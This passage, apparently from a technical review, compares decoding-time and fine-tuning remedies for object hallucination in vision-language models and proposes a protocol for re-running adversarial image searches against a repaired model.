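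*One Token, Two Fates* (Fa, Duan et al., 2026) adds visual information from a second, altered copy of the image. It also runs the model with only five of the image's visual tokens, and uses the difference from the run with the full image to push the model's internal vectors towards what the full image contributes. The method increases response time by only 6%.

The table compares the reported POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 with and without these methods and the checker from Zhang and colleagues.

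| Method | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allouche and Keshet | 79.8% | 87.9% | 8.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 82.0% | 86.1% | 4.1 points |
| Fa and colleagues | 84.8% | 86.8% | 2.0 points |

The three final scores are within two points of each other, while the starting scores for the same model differ by five. Most of the difference between the gains therefore comes from the baselines, and comparing only the gains would be misleading. The results also vary by model. Fa and colleagues' method left MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the COCO questions unchanged at 76.8%.

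On Qwen2.5-VL, the model GHOST fine-tuned, LIME lowered the per-caption CHAIR score from 25.6% to 21.2%, a relative reduction of 17%. GHOST's fine-tuning achieved a relative reduction of 24%, but from a baseline of 3.8%. The captioning tests were clearly very different, so we can't tell from these numbers which approach works better.

These methods avoid the risk that new training damages other abilities, and a developer can switch them off, but they slow down every answer. At its strictest setting, Zhang and colleagues' method took four times as long as M3ID, an earlier method of the same kind. Relying more on the image may also be the wrong remedy for GHOST's images, because the misleading cue is in the image itself. If the vision encoder represents a banana's stem as something like a blade, giving the image more weight could make the model more likely to report a knife.

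### Attacking the repaired model again

A model can learn to resist the images it was trained on and remain just as easy to mislead with new ones. Neither the GHOST nor the DASH experiment rules this out. GHOST reports no new attack on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL. DASH's held-out clusters are a closer test, but they came from the original search, which targeted PaliGemma before it was fine-tuned. A new search against the fine-tuned model might find different weaknesses.

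For GHOST, the test could work like this:

1. Choose photographs that played no part in the training, including some for objects outside the ten it covered. Keep those to which both the original and the repaired model answer "No".
2. Run the full search separately against each model, with the same penalties, number of attempts and detector.
3. Have people check a sample of the successes for the target object.
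4. Measure both models' recall on photographs that contain the object.
5. Repeat the procedure with a third model, trained on ordinary images instead of misleading ones.

Both models need to be tested on the same photographs because GHOST normally discards those to which the tested model already answers "Yes". If training corrects some of these errors, GHOST would otherwise keep photographs for the retrained model that it discarded for the original, and these may be easier to turn into successful attacks. If training changes the vision encoder, the researchers also have to retrain the mapper, because an outdated one would weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

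The results need to be read together:

| Images from the old search | New search succeeds | Recall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rarely mislead the model | as often as before | unchanged | the model learned only the old cues |
| rarely mislead the model | less often | unchanged | the model is harder to mislead |
| rarely mislead the model | less often | lower | the model says "No" more readily |

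The researchers should also run the search against the repaired model for more than the usual 100 updates. If the success rate then returns to its level before training, the training has made misleading images slower to find but hasn't removed the weakness.

The main run would take less than six hours on one A100, at 10 seconds per photograph and 1,000 photographs for each of the two models. If the success rate were 30% for the original model and 25% for the repaired one, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, so that five-point improvement would be detectable. Repeating DASH's search would be harder, because it depends on access to a searchable index of ReLAION-5B.

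If the new search still succeeds, its images can go into another round of training. Alternating between attack and repair is known as adversarial training. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst images the search can find:

minimise over weights: average of [ maximum over images without the object: −log p("No" | question, image) ]

The formula assumes that the object is absent. This becomes less reliable with each round because, as the model improves, correct answers make up a larger share of the apparent successes. Training on them would teach the model to answer that visible objects are absent, so the human check and measuring recall become more important in later rounds.
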